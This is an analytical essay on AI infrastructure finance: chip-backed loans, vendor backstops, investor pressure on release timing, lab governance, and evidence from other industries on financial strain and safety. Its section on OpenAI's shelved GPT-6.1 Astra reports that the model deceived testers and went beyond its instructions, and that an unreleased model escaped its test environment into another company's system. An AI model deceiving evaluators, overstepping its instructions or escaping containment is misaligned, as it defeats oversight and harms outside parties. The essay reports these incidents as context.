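Suppose a vehicle buys $1 billion of chips, borrowing $700 million of the price and repaying it in four equal yearly payments of $175 million. The table compares the remaining debt with the value of the chips at the end of each year, in millions of dollars.

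| End of year | Still owed | Chips losing 35% a year | Chips losing 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 525 | 650 | 500 |
| 2 | 350 | 423 | 250 |
| 3 | 175 | 275 | 125 |
| 4 | 0 | 179 | 63 |

If the chips lose 35% of their value a year, they always cover the debt. If they lose 50%, they fall short for the first three years. The gap is widest after the second year, when a lender who seized the chips would recover $250 million of the $350 million owed. The second year also determines the highest yearly loss at which the chips always cover the debt. After two years they must be worth at least 35% of their original price, so the yearly loss d must satisfy (1 − d)² ≥ 0.35, which limits it to about 41%. Even the distressed-sale estimates are just below that limit.

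Actual loans are often less cautious than the one in this example. CoreWeave said its December loan would finance more than 90% of the equipment. If the example loan were $900 million, the chips would be worth less than the outstanding debt for the first two years, even if they lost 35% of their value a year. If the $700 million loan instead ran for five years and the customer contracts for three, as with the August 2026 loan, $280 million would still be owed when the contracts expired. The chips would then be worth about $275 million at 35% a year, or $125 million at 50%.

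Lenders lose money only if the customer stops paying, or a contract ends early, while the chips are worth less than the outstanding loan. A slump would probably cause both the lost payments and the low chip prices.

### Guarantees from the companies that sell the chips

In June 2026 the asset managers Apollo and Blackstone created a special-purpose vehicle to raise $35 billion for Anthropic's computing capacity. *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?*, a Chicago Booth article by Stefan Hepp, explains that the vehicle buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic, whose payments service the debt. The debt stays off Anthropic's books. If Anthropic stopped paying, the vehicle could sell the chips, and Broadcom, which manufactures them, has promised to cover any shortfall between the sale price and the debt.

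Because of that guarantee, the lenders who are repaid first charge little more than they would charge Broadcom. Investors who bought the riskier junior notes depend on the value of the chips. Hepp objects that the guarantee would be weakest when lenders needed it. If Anthropic and other developers stopped paying for chips, used chips would flood the market while Broadcom was losing sales of new ones.

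Nvidia does something similar on a larger scale by offering backstops, which are promises to cover a shortfall if a borrower or customer cannot pay. In September 2025 it agreed to buy up to $6.3 billion of capacity that CoreWeave fails to sell until 2032. Its newer programme typically guarantees a cloud company's rental income for six years in return for a share of any income above the guaranteed level. In an example from Nishball and colleagues, the company rents out a chip for $6.75 an hour against a guarantee of $3.68, and Nvidia takes 40% of the difference, or $1.23. They argue that without such guarantees lenders would finance almost nothing beyond five-year contracts with the largest technology companies. Their firm sells advice to these lenders and benefits if the market grows.

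Google has backed $1.8 billion of lease payments at TeraWulf, a Bitcoin miner that now hosts AI data centres, in exchange for rights to about 8% of its shares. Chip makers gain sales from such guarantees at no immediate cost, much as equipment makers gained sales by lending to their customers in the telecom boom. Nvidia is careful about what it guarantees. Its August 2026 promise of up to $105 billion to protect the value of data centres for OpenAI covers buildings, power and transmission but not Nvidia's own equipment.

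Hepp also ran a stress test of the whole system, in which a severe loss of confidence cut the value of AI-related shares by $10 trillion to $14 trillion. He estimated that lenders would permanently lose $60 billion to $140 billion. That is 6% to 13% of the main kinds of AI debt, which by his figures total about $1.07 trillion if they do not overlap. Loans to specialist cloud companies against chips and other assets make up about $35 billion of that total. Most of the losses would fall outside the banks, first on private credit funds and then on the pension plans, endowments and insurers that invest in them.

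The scenario is an illustration and has no assigned probability. Hepp estimated the size of private lending himself, and he could not reliably measure the vendors' guarantees. He expects losses to appear slowly, as failed refinancings and delayed projects, because most of these lenders do not depend on short-term funding that could vanish in days. A developer would then notice trouble mainly when it was offered worse terms on its next computing contract.

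### Who bears the loss when chips age quickly

A developer with a take-or-pay contract pays the same rent whatever the chips are worth. If the chips lose half their value in a year, CoreWeave will own less valuable equipment when the contract ends, and its lenders will have less valuable collateral. The developer will be paying more than rivals who rent later at lower prices. That hurts its margins but does not give it a deadline for raising money.

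Some leases put more of the risk on the user. SpaceX rents chips from an investment vehicle that Apollo manages, and each quarter it pays one-twentieth of their cost plus a fixed rate. It therefore pays for the chips in full over five years, and reportedly must pay even if the equipment fails. A developer on such terms would bear the whole cost of early obsolescence, though still in equal instalments set from the start.

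Chip-backed loans can make it harder for an AI developer to renegotiate its cloud bill. In one of CoreWeave's loans, amending a customer's contract to cut its value by 3% or more triggers a provision that Cape Fear Advisors identify as the "Amortization Tracker", which presumably makes CoreWeave repay faster. A cloud company that must satisfy lenders has less freedom to be lenient than a supplier that owns shares in the developer, so a struggling developer might have to pay in full or default.

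Refinancing puts pressure mainly on CoreWeave. Its interest bill of $846 million in the third quarter was more than twice its adjusted operating income, and it has ruled out new unsecured debt for now (Dina, 2026, *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*). It could try to pass higher interest costs on to developers. Nishball and colleagues calculate that raising a cloud company's borrowing cost from 5.62% to 10% would cut its pre-tax margin from 14.8% to 5.4%. To restore the margin, it would have to raise prices by about 11%. CoreWeave's prices rose by about 25% in July 2026 alone because chips were scarce. A developer's computing bill therefore depends far more on demand for chips than on the terms of the loans secured on them.

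Lenders look at the customer, so a developer with weak finances also pays more because of its own credit rating. The 2.25-point gap between the March and May loans would come to about $16 million in the first year of a $700 million loan, or nearly 6% of the $282 million the contract has to bring in. A developer could reduce that cost by showing lenders steady, growing revenue, which gives it a modest incentive to sell quickly.

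Contract renewals could weaken the claim. Contracts that cloud companies signed in 2023 and 2024 start to expire in 2027. If there are spare chips then, developers could renew at lower rents or leave, and CoreWeave and its lenders would take the loss. Developers are worse off when chips hold their value. CoreWeave charges more than $40 million a year per megawatt on short contracts, compared with $20 million to $25 million on contracts of four or five years, so a developer that had to renew for a short term in a market like that of late 2026 could see its bill nearly double.

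Doubts about the value of chips are most likely to strain a developer's own cash through prepayments. If lenders lend less against the chips, the cloud company has to raise the rest elsewhere, and it can ask its customers to pay more upfront. CoreWeave's customers have typically paid 15% to 25% of the contract's value at signing. Customers without a credit rating may have to pay 25% to 30%, which for a modest cluster of 1,024 chips over four years is about $30 million before the developer has sold anything. Some cloud companies demand the full price in advance for one-year rentals.

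CoreWeave expected about $9 billion of prepayments and deposits in the three months after its November results, more than $3 billion of it for equipment already running. Having to find cash this early puts financing pressure on a developer and adds the risk that it won't get the money back. OpenAI's contract lets it recover unused prepayments after certain delays, but CoreWeave will have spent much of the money on construction by then, and the refund would be a claim on a company whose ordinary notes trade at about 74 cents on the dollar.

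The large prepayments of 2026, however, came during a shortage, when cloud companies could demand almost any terms, so they may reflect sellers' bargaining power more than lenders' doubts. CoreWeave has not disclosed which customers will pay the $9 billion, and it redacted the customers' names in the March and May loans, so outsiders cannot check whether the developers with the least cash are paying the most up front. The triggers that Cape Fear Advisors found in the filed agreements concern breaches, amendments and CoreWeave's bankruptcy, not how fast a developer's sales grow. Linking chip lending to a rushed product would require a developer's internal forecasts showing that a prepayment or renewal date drove a launch or a sales target.

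## Investor expectations and the decision to release a model

Shareholders in an AI developer care when its next model goes on sale because their returns depend on how fast the developer grows. They gain a lot if it grows faster than expected, but they can lose money even when growth is good, because the share price already assumes very fast growth. A lender with a claim on CoreWeave's chips, by contrast, gains nothing when the developer renting them grows faster than expected.

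### How investors affect a release date

Investors influence a company mainly through the price they will pay for new shares. They rarely tell it to launch a product by a certain date.

Suppose a developer sells $10 billion a year and investors value it at 20 times its sales, or $200 billion. It plans to raise $20 billion and has a model nearly ready that would add $2 billion a year in sales. If it releases the model before the funding round, the company is worth $240 billion and the new investors get 7.7% (20 out of 260). If it spends three more months on tests and releases the model after the round, they get 9.1% (20 out of 220). The delay costs existing shareholders an extra 1.4% of a company that will soon be worth about $260 billion, or $3.6 billion, while the lost sales come to only $500 million.

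This assumes that investors look only at current sales. If they knew about the model and already counted three-quarters of its future sales, the delay would cost the existing shareholders $0.8 billion on top of the lost sales. A funding round therefore creates the most pressure to release when investors can't see, or don't believe, what the company has in development.

Developers also pay staff partly in shares, so employees lose money when a delay lowers the share price. But they can push for caution too. Some staff had resigned and former researchers had published warnings before OpenAI began to discuss slowing down in September 2026, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026).

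A listed company has to publish its sales every three months. Anthropic has been listed only since November 2026, and The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) predicts that it will spend its first years asking investors for patience. Investors may not have much. Mowshowitz noted that prediction markets marked the company down by roughly 4% when its slower third-quarter growth became public, even though traders already knew that it had had a difficult summer. He partly blames customers' dislike of some of its models at a time when OpenAI's were impressive. But listing removes one source of pressure, since a listed company can sell more shares at almost any time and depends less on closing a funding round by a particular date.

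### The vendor's calculation

A vendor deciding whether to release a system before testing it weighs different gains and losses than the agency that buys it. The vendor receives revenue before the harm occurs, and much of that harm falls on people who have no contract with the vendor. Limited liability also caps shareholders' losses at the value of their shares.

The vendor does better by releasing without the test if

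R > p · d · min(sH, W)

R is the extra profit from releasing early, and p is the chance that the model does serious harm that the test would have prevented. H is the size of that harm, and s is the share of it that the vendor bears through damages, refunds and lost customers. W is the amount shareholders still have at stake when those losses come due, and d is the value today of a dollar paid on that date. Shareholders lose the smaller of sH and W, because they cannot lose more than they have at stake.

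The table shows the highest chance of harm at which each of five vendors would still release early, assuming an early profit of $0.5 billion and a possible harm of $40 billion, a quarter of which the vendor bears after three years. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Vendor | Gain from early release | Most it can lose | Yearly discount rate | Releases early if the chance of harm is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
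| Secure | 0.5 | 10 | 10% | 6.7% |
| Pays 16% to borrow | 0.5 | 10 | 16% | 7.8% |
| Discounts the future heavily | 0.5 | 10 | 50% | 17% |
| Near insolvency | 0.5 | 2 | 10% | 33% |
| About to raise $20 billion | 4.1 | 10 | 10% | 55% |

Even the secure vendor takes too much risk. If it bore all of the harm, it would release early only when the risk was below 1.7%, although a full calculation would also count customers' benefits from having the model sooner.

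Ordinary differences in borrowing costs hardly matter. Investors were demanding about 16% on CoreWeave's unsecured notes in December, and a vendor that discounted at that rate would behave almost like a financially secure one. To reach 17%, its managers would have to discount at about 50% a year, which might make sense if they expected to lose the company or their jobs.

Limited liability caps shareholders' losses, and the cap matters most when a firm is near insolvency. If a vendor with $2 billion in equity incurs a $10 billion liability, its shareholders lose only the $2 billion, and the remaining $8 billion falls on its victims and lenders. Economists call such a firm "judgment-proof". No large AI developer is close to this position, and Anthropic's cash would pay for almost any error in a benefits office. The cap is more likely to matter for small companies that build on a developer's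 model and sell the result to agencies. It also matters for catastrophes. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) highlights a warning that the insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

The last row adds the $3.6 billion from the funding example to the $0.5 billion of early profit. This result is the most extreme and the least robust. If investors had already counted three-quarters of the model's sales, the threshold would drop to 17%.

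A scandal also costs existing shareholders more if it breaks before a funding round closes. If such a scandal halved the company's value for a few months, from $240 billion to $120 billion, the new investors would get 14.3% of the company instead of 7.7%, and existing shareholders would lose another $17 billion even if the company later recovered completely. If any harm were certain to surface that quickly, the threshold would fall from 55% to 17%. If investors had also priced in three-quarters of the sales, it would fall to about 5%, and the company that needed money would be slightly more careful than the financially secure one.

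I expect financing pressure to make a developer more careful about failures that reach the news within weeks and less careful about failures that take years to find. A model that breaks into another company's computers gets noticed quickly. Wrongful benefit refusals may go unnoticed for years, since many of the people refused never appeal, and those who do usually blame the agency.

### What researchers expect companies to do

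The interviews by Field and colleagues are the closest thing to testimony on how AI companies weigh money against holding a model back. Financial pressure was the most common reason participants gave for expecting public release, appearing in 10 of 25 transcripts. One participant, a startup founder, argued that "holding a model back is expensive" because the companies must raise billions every year and show investors growing revenue.

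That founder had a common view of the industry but, as far as the study shows, no inside knowledge of a frontier developer's decisions. Seven of the 25 participants worked at frontier AI companies during the interviews in August and September 2025, and four had worked at one before. Nine were academics, and the remaining five came from other companies and nonprofits. Ten joined through personal contacts or other participants' recommendations, so they may share opinions. The first author alone sorted the answers into themes, and Claude, Anthropic's own model, classified each person's position on questions such as whether companies would release models.

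The count of 10 also combines two pressures, because Field and colleagues grouped dependence on investors with the argument that no company can risk withholding a model while its rivals sell theirs. Rivalry would put just as much pressure on a company with no debts and patient shareholders. Six transcripts did contain comments on differences in business model or culture, including the point that a laboratory inside a large technology company may find it easier to withhold a model. That fits the idea that Google has more room to do so than OpenAI.

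It is unclear whether these findings carry over to public services. The interviewers asked about AI that can speed up AI research, which a developer has a strong reason to keep to itself. The risk of helping competitors came up in twelve transcripts, and financial pressure came up in fewer. A tool for sorting disability claims has no such value inside the company, so the company has less reason not to sell it. Participants also generally used "internal" to mean withheld from the public and commercial customers, but not necessarily from government agencies, so a company could supply an army with a model it kept off the market.

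### The model OpenAI did not release

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that the model had shown high levels of deception in tests and had gone beyond what testers asked it to do without checking back. OpenAI has the tightest finances of the three developers compared earlier, so this decision counts against the simple version of the claim, that the company most in need of revenue always releases first.

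It was also the second time in two months that OpenAI had slowed down. In July an unreleased model escaped from its test environment and got into another company's system. Sam Altman, the chief executive, calls this the company's biggest wake-up call in Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). OpenAI then paused frontier training and moved resources to safety, according to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the pause lasted two weeks for some training and longer for some larger runs, one of which restarted on 28 August.

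OpenAI's customers already had new models to buy when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two smaller models, Sol and Luna, the week before the announcement (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). OpenAI had planned to release the shelved model in October, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, arrived 17 to 47 days after that planned date, on 17 November (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*).

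OpenAI's sales averaged about $109 million a day in the third quarter. If GPT-6.1 Astra would have raised sales by 5% (a guess), the delay cost OpenAI between $90 million and $260 million, or at most a little over 2% of one quarter's operating loss. Even that may be too high, because a company that is turning customers away loses less by withholding a product. By Siddiqui's account, OpenAI was so short of compute in September that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan. But releasing GPT-6.1 Astra would have eased the shortage if it did the same work with less compute, and OpenAI hasn't published what the model cost to run.

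The decision was still meaningful even though OpenAI lost little by it. OpenAI could not have known in September how soon a successor would pass its tests, and it would have lost much more if the repair had taken a year. But because the loss was small, we can't infer from this case what OpenAI would do if a model it needed for a share sale failed a test.

OpenAI may also have delayed the model to protect its reputation. Releasing a deceptive model about three months after the July incident would have risked a scandal while the company was preparing to sell shares. Under the theoretical model described above, a cash-hungry company becomes cautious in that situation. The announcement came a day before AI executives met President Trump (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026). Two weeks earlier, Altman had given a similar reason, saying that the shift towards safety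 would have a cost but that it was worth paying to maintain confidence in US developers (Bloomberg, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development*, 2026).

I think reputation explains a good part of the decision. However, OpenAI confirmed it only after the Wall Street Journal had reported it, and a company that wanted credit for caution would probably have announced it first. The motive matters less for the claim about financing than it may seem. If customers and investors punish visible failures, then investors sometimes restrain a release, whatever the managers feel about safety.

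That restraint applies only to the failures people are watching for. OpenAI tested for deception and for whether the model stayed within its instructions. A model could pass those tests and still misread the medical evidence in a disability claim, and a benefits agency would have to find that out itself.

Older evidence points the other way. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (April 2025) described a Financial Times report that testers had less than a week to check a forthcoming major model, less time than they had for earlier ones. The report also alleged that many tests were run on earlier versions of models than the ones released to the public. OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety. Around the same time, it reserved the right to adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

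OpenAI seems to have become more cautious between 2025 and 2026 while its losses grew. On 18 November 2026, the day after GPT-6.2 Astra came out, OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that stricter requirements were slowing its releases. This fits poorly with the claim that financing pressure speeds up releases if losses are the measure of that pressure. It fits better if cash is the measure, because OpenAI had raised $122 billion earlier in 2026 and could afford to wait.

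Governments can also delay a launch. In June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and to have access approved customer by customer, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026).

Rivalry is still the pressure that developers themselves talk about. At the end of November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared safety limits for all developers. According to the summary in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI argues that a company that holds back alone can fall behind its competitors, and that OpenAI's own pause hurt its competitive position.

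### Who can stop a release

A chief executive normally decides when to release a model. The board can dismiss the chief executive, and at most companies investors elect the board and can replace it. Anthropic and OpenAI have both weakened investors' control over their boards.

Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation gives its directors legal room to weigh other interests against those of shareholders. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* gives the decision whether to deploy an AI system as an example. *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, explains that the status can block a lawsuit from investors who are angry that the board put safety first. But the status only permits directors to be careful and doesn't oblige them to delay a release. Anthropic gave this lack of direct accountability as a reason for adding a trust.

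Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove four of the company's seven directors. It cannot veto a model's release, so to stop one, its trustees would have to persuade the directors or replace enough of them. But for one of the four seats, the board's nominating committee can reject the trust's choice of director, or its attempt to remove the director without cause, and put the matter to an employee vote. The founders elect the other three directors. In a serious dispute, each side would be sure of three seats, and the employees could decide the seventh. Mowshowitz likewise concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

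In October 2026 the trust lacked even a nominal majority on the board, because one of its four board seats was empty. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, found that the charter then in force gave the chief executive the deciding vote in a tie. If the six sitting directors had split evenly over a release, Dario Amodei would have decided it.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has used its power to appoint directors. It chose Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft; and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. There is no public record of it removing a director or opposing a launch, but this is limited evidence of inactivity because the trust agreement is secret, the trust doesn't have to file public reports, and it could have influenced a decision privately. When Anthropic set up the trust,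 the trustees received a right to advance notice of certain important board actions, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023).

The special share held by Anthropic's founders carries 50.1% of the general shareholder vote. Weinberg and Pau (2026) reported in *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* that its purpose was to help insulate the founders from outside shareholders. An investor who wanted faster launches could not elect new directors against the founders' wishes. If the founders cannot agree among themselves, their votes follow those of the other shareholders. The share is only weeks old, and no such contest has taken place. It also does not restrain founders who want to launch quickly themselves.

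I'd guess that most of investors' influence comes from something other than voting rights. Shareholders who can't elect a director can still sell their shares, which lowers the value of employees' pay. Google can defer some of its promised financing if Anthropic misses revenue targets, no matter who sits on the board.

In February 2026, Anthropic gave up federal business by refusing to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes. The same month, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*, the company withdrew an earlier pledge to pause development in some circumstances, arguing that the world would be less safe if one company stopped while others raced. Anthropic's structure allowed management to turn down revenue but did not prevent it from dropping a promise that could have cost the company much more.

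OpenAI's foundation has the more explicit power. Under terms that the attorneys general of Delaware and California accepted in October 2025, the nonprofit foundation appoints the directors of the business, and its safety committee can halt the release of a model even when the company's own rules would allow it. Jain, a company executive, gave OpenAI's public explanation for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, so management appears to have made the decision, although the committee may have had a part in it.

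The nonprofit has used its control over the leadership once. In November 2023, under an earlier version of the structure, its board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The dispute was not publicly about a model release. Nearly all of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and a sale of employees' shares at a valuation of about $86 billion was pending. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. Loyalty to him surely mattered as well as money, but although the directors had no duty to investors, they could not run the company without the employees who held its shares.

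## How financial pressure has affected safety in other industries

Airlines, factories and nursing homes have a long history of financial trouble, and people outside the firms count at least some of the injuries. Economists have used these counts to test whether firms under financial pressure take more risks with other people's safety.

Financial pressure could plausibly make a firm either less safe or safer. Maintenance and training pay off slowly, and managers find it hard to show investors the value of preventing an accident, so safety spending is easy to cut when money is short. But heavy debt can also force managers to run a firm more efficiently, and an efficient firm may have fewer accidents.

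Comparing rich firms with poor ones does not establish whether financial pressure makes firms less safe, because bad management may cause an airline both to lose money and to crash planes. In that case, more cash would not make the airline safer. The better studies therefore look for differences in firms' finances that have little to do with how well they are managed.

### Comparing a firm with itself

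Comparing the same firm in better and worse years helps separate the effect of its finances from that of its management, whose quality usually changes slowly. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, did this for 35 large US airlines between 1957 and 1986. She related each airline's accidents to its operating margin (profit before interest and tax as a share of sales) in the previous year, because an accident can reduce the current year's profit. An airline whose margin was 7.6 percentage points higher had 7.4% fewer accidents. At early-1980s accident rates, that meant 3.17 accidents per million flights instead of 3.42, or one fewer accident every eight years for an airline with half a million flights a year.

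That estimate comes from comparing airlines with each other as well as over time, and it falls just short of statistical significance. When Rose compared each airline only with its own average, the effect became larger and more precise. It should have shrunk if good managers explained both the profits and the safety. Another economist, Evans, got nearly the same estimate from 105 carriers. Earlier studies had found little connection, but they used small samples, and accidents are rare. The average airline in Rose's data had a fatal accident about every six years. The main weakness of her method is that other things besides an airline's profits can change in a bad year.

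Among smaller airlines, the same rise in margin was associated with roughly 15% to 20% fewer accidents, while Rose found no clear effect for the largest airlines. Accidents are too rare to prove that size matters, but the same difference appears more strongly in reports of near misses and other hazards. Rose suggests this may be because regulators watch the largest airlines more closely, or because these airlines can raise money more easily.

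*How Do Firm Financial Conditions Affect Product Quality and Pricing?* (Phillips and Sertsios, 2013) found that airlines in financial distress mishandled more bags and had fewer flights arriving on time. Bankruptcy affected quality differently from distress. Because US courts hold off creditors while a bankrupt airline reorganises, this difference suggests that the immediate need for cash matters, not just weak finances. Late flights and mishandled bags are poor measures of safety, though.

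Workplace injuries are more common than plane crashes, which makes them easier to study. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, matched the injury records of US workplaces from 2002 to 2009 to the accounts of the 2,251 firms that owned them. They compared each workplace with itself over time and allowed for changes in its industry and state. When a firm's debt rose by about 22 cents per dollar of assets (one standard deviation), injuries rose by 5.6% the following year. Injuries that kept someone off work for at least a day rose by 6.5%. These effects are larger than earlier estimates of the drop in injuries after a government inspection that ends in a fine.

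Cohn and Wardlaw found that past debt predicted injuries but future debt did not, which makes it less likely that the injuries caused the debt. Firms with more cash also seemed safer, but that connection disappeared when they compared each workplace with itself over time. Part of the apparent effect of money therefore probably comes from management or some other lasting difference between firms.

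### Cash shocks unrelated to safety

Cohn and Wardlaw looked for events that changed some firms' cash for reasons unrelated to safety, and compared the affected workplaces with similar unaffected ones. This approximates the ideal experiment of giving extra money to randomly chosen firms and counting the accidents afterwards.

| Event | Affected workplaces | Change in injuries | Change if the cash shock were one standard deviation | Main weakness |
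|---|---|---|---|---|
| US tax holiday in 2004 on profits brought home from abroad | Those of firms with foreign profits | Down about 2% | Down 8.7% | Less certain when the comparison workplaces came from the same industry |
| Credit crunch of 2007 and 2008 | Those of firms with a lot of debt due within a year | Up 3% to 4% | Up 11.9% | Injury trends already differed before the crisis |
| Oil price changes, 2002 to 2009 | Non-oil workplaces owned by oil producers | Down about 2% each time the price doubled | Down 8.4% | Only 150 workplaces, in 19 firms |

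Cohn and Wardlaw emphasise the larger figures, which are for a change in yearly cash flow equal to 14.6% of a firm's assets. They estimate that the tax holiday and the credit crunch were only about 30% of that size, so the actual changes in injuries were much smaller. The average workplace in the sample had about 350 employees and 15 injuries a year, so even a 10% change would mean a difference of only one or two injuries a year.

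Each of these experiments has a serious flaw, but the flaws are different. Bad management can't easily explain all three results, because the same firms would have to be badly managed in ways that happened to line up with foreign profits, debt due dates and the price of oil. Injuries also responded more strongly to the tax holiday and to oil prices in firms with more debt, as expected if the shortage of money was the cause.

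Not every study links financial pressure to worse safety. Filer and Golbe found in 2003 that firms with more debt had fewer safety violations. Cohn and Wardlaw reply that the 2003 sample was small, that the study did not compare each firm with itself over time, and that a firm can cut safety spending without breaking a rule.

Product recalls show the same pattern outside the workplace. *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures* (Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam, 2017) found that firms with more debt, or closer to financial distress, had more recalls and more severe ones. To test whether financial pressure was responsible, it used two sudden industry-wide falls in cash flow, which no single firm's managers could have caused. Firms that had more debt due when the 2008 crisis began also had more recalls afterwards.

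Firms announce recalls themselves, so recall figures reflect their willingness to admit faults as well as the faults themselves. If struggling firms hide faults to save money, these figures understate the effect of debt. A careful firm might also recall products that a careless one would leave on sale.

Fast growth can cause accidents even when a firm has enough money. Cohn and Wardlaw list it among the alternative explanations for their results, because a fast-growing firm uses up cash while its new and overworked staff have more injuries. *Plant Operations and Product Recalls in the Automotive Industry* reports that car makers recalled more cars when their factories ran closer to full capacity and when they offered more options per model. An AI developer that grows very fast while short of chips is in a similar position to those car makers, and it might make the same sort of mistakes even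 without debt.

### Pressure from lenders and from forecasts

Most corporate loans contain covenants, which are conditions such as a limit on total debt. Breaking one gives the lender power over the borrower. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) found that workplace safety got worse after such breaches, as creditors pushed firms to cut costs. This is the most direct evidence that lenders can affect safety, but it applies only loosely to the AI industry, because the borrowers with demanding loan terms are mostly cloud companies like CoreWeave, which do not decide when a model is ready for use in a benefits office.

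Investors' forecasts affect developers more directly. According to The Pump Handle, a public health blog, a study by Caskey and Ozel found more injuries at firms that just met or slightly beat analysts' profit forecasts than at firms that beat them comfortably or missed them. Managers who could just reach the target seem to have cut safety spending to get there. A general shortage of money can't explain the pattern, because the firms that missed their forecasts probably had less to spend.

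BYU reported that a later study by Madsen, covering 133 US airlines between 1990 and 2007, found them safest when their profits were far above or far below their recent level. For every 10% that an airline's results differed from its profit goal, in either direction, an accident was 7% less likely. Rose, by contrast, found that lower profits went with more accidents. Both may be right, since the studies cover different periods and airlines, and Madsen measured profits against each airline's own goal. An airline that has already missed its target by a wide margin gains little from cutting maintenance, and a crash could put it out of business.

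The type of shareholder may matter too. In *Product Recalls, Resource Reallocation, and Contagion along the Supply Chain* (2013), an earlier draft of their work on recalls, Kini and colleagues found fewer recalls at firms with more "dedicated" institutional shareholders, which hold large stakes for a long time. The draft covers 816 recalls between 2006 and 2010. Less short-term pressure on managers could explain this result. It would also fit evidence that workplace injuries fall after private-equity funds buy companies, since managers then no longer have to satisfy the stock market every quarter.

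### Nursing homes and public money

Private equity seems to have had the opposite effect in nursing homes. Of the industries studied, nursing homes are the closest to public-sector AI, because the average US home gets 75% of its revenue from the government. Private-equity funds buy companies largely with borrowed money and aim to sell them at a profit within several years. They owned less than 1% of US skilled nursing facilities in 2005 and 9% by 2015, according to NBER's *How Patients Fare When Private Equity Funds Acquire Nursing Homes* (2021).

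Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2024), in *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, studied 1,674 nursing homes that private-equity funds bought between 2000 and 2017, along with thousands of other for-profit homes. They followed 4.2 million patients on short stays paid for by Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans. Going to a fund-owned home raised a patient's risk of dying during the stay or in the 90 days after it by 11%. *Does Private Equity Investment in Healthcare Benefit Patients?*, an earlier version of the study, estimated a 10% increase, or 20,150 additional deaths over twelve years.

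A simple comparison of the same homes before and after the purchase shows mortality rising by only about 2%, which understates the effect because the new owners took in healthier patients. Gupta and colleagues instead relied on people's tendency to choose a nursing home near where they live. Living closer to a fund-owned home made a patient much more likely to go there but had no visible connection with how ill she was. The 11% figure comes from patients whose choice depended on distance. An agency could be misled in the same way if it tried an AI system on its easiest cases and then compared the system's error rate with that of staff who handled every case.

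The nursing homes' accounts and staffing records suggest how the harm came about. After a purchase, interest payments more than tripled, and nursing assistants, who provide most of the daily care, worked 3% fewer hours per patient. Quality fell most in homes with more debt and in homes that got more of their revenue from Medicare. But the homes also increased the number of registered nurses, who treat the sickest patients, and a few patients did slightly better than they would have elsewhere.

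The study doesn't show how much of the harm came from debt, because the 11% also includes the effects of the management fees, building sales and stronger profit incentives that come with a purchase by a fund. Funds choose which homes to buy, so the result may not apply to homes they passed over.

Other research on nursing homes is more mixed. Huang and Bowblis used a similar method on five chains in Ohio and found little sign that quality fell, though they did not look at deaths. Gandhi, Song and Upadrashta found that homes owned by funds hired more nursing staff where they faced strong competition and fewer where they did not. Two studies of the COVID-19 pandemic found that fund-owned homes did as well as other homes or better.

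### What carries over to public-sector AI

Financial pressure does more damage when buyers can't see quality or can't leave. Patients and their families hardly respond to the government's star ratings of nursing homes, so a home that cuts staff loses few customers. Benefits claimants have even less influence because they can't switch at all. But the agency buys the software, and unlike a nursing-home patient, it can demand an error rate before it pays. Whether public-sector AI resembles nursing homes therefore depends largely on whether agencies test what they buy. The small number of AI developers also makes harm from financial pressure more likely. Gandhi and colleagues found harm where competition was weak, and in the 2013 draft, firms with a larger market share had more recalls.

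The pattern is also more likely where errors are poorly counted. An airline can't hide a crash, and US employers have to log injuries, but a wrongly refused benefits claim is usually recorded as an ordinary refusal. In Rose's data, airlines reported only 1% to 5% as many hazardous incidents on international flights as on comparable domestic ones, even though international flights had about a 35% higher accident risk. She suspects that part of the gap comes from poor reporting, since US regulators knew less about what happened outside domestic airspace. A low number of recorded errors in a benefits system would be similarly weak evidence that it works. Hospitals are better placed to detect errors because they record deaths and complications whether or not they use AI.

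The firms in these studies had reason to be careful because they were liable for harm, but many still cut corners. Cohn and Wardlaw estimate that each injury costs the employer about $99,000, mainly through higher wages for risky work and lost production. In the 2013 draft, a recall cost the average firm's shareholders $286 million. An AI vendor normally bears a smaller share of the harm, so financial pressure is more likely to lead it to cut corners unless its contract holds it liable. This effect is probably weaker for a large developer than for a small vendor, since a large developer could lose business customers around the world after a scandal in one government department.

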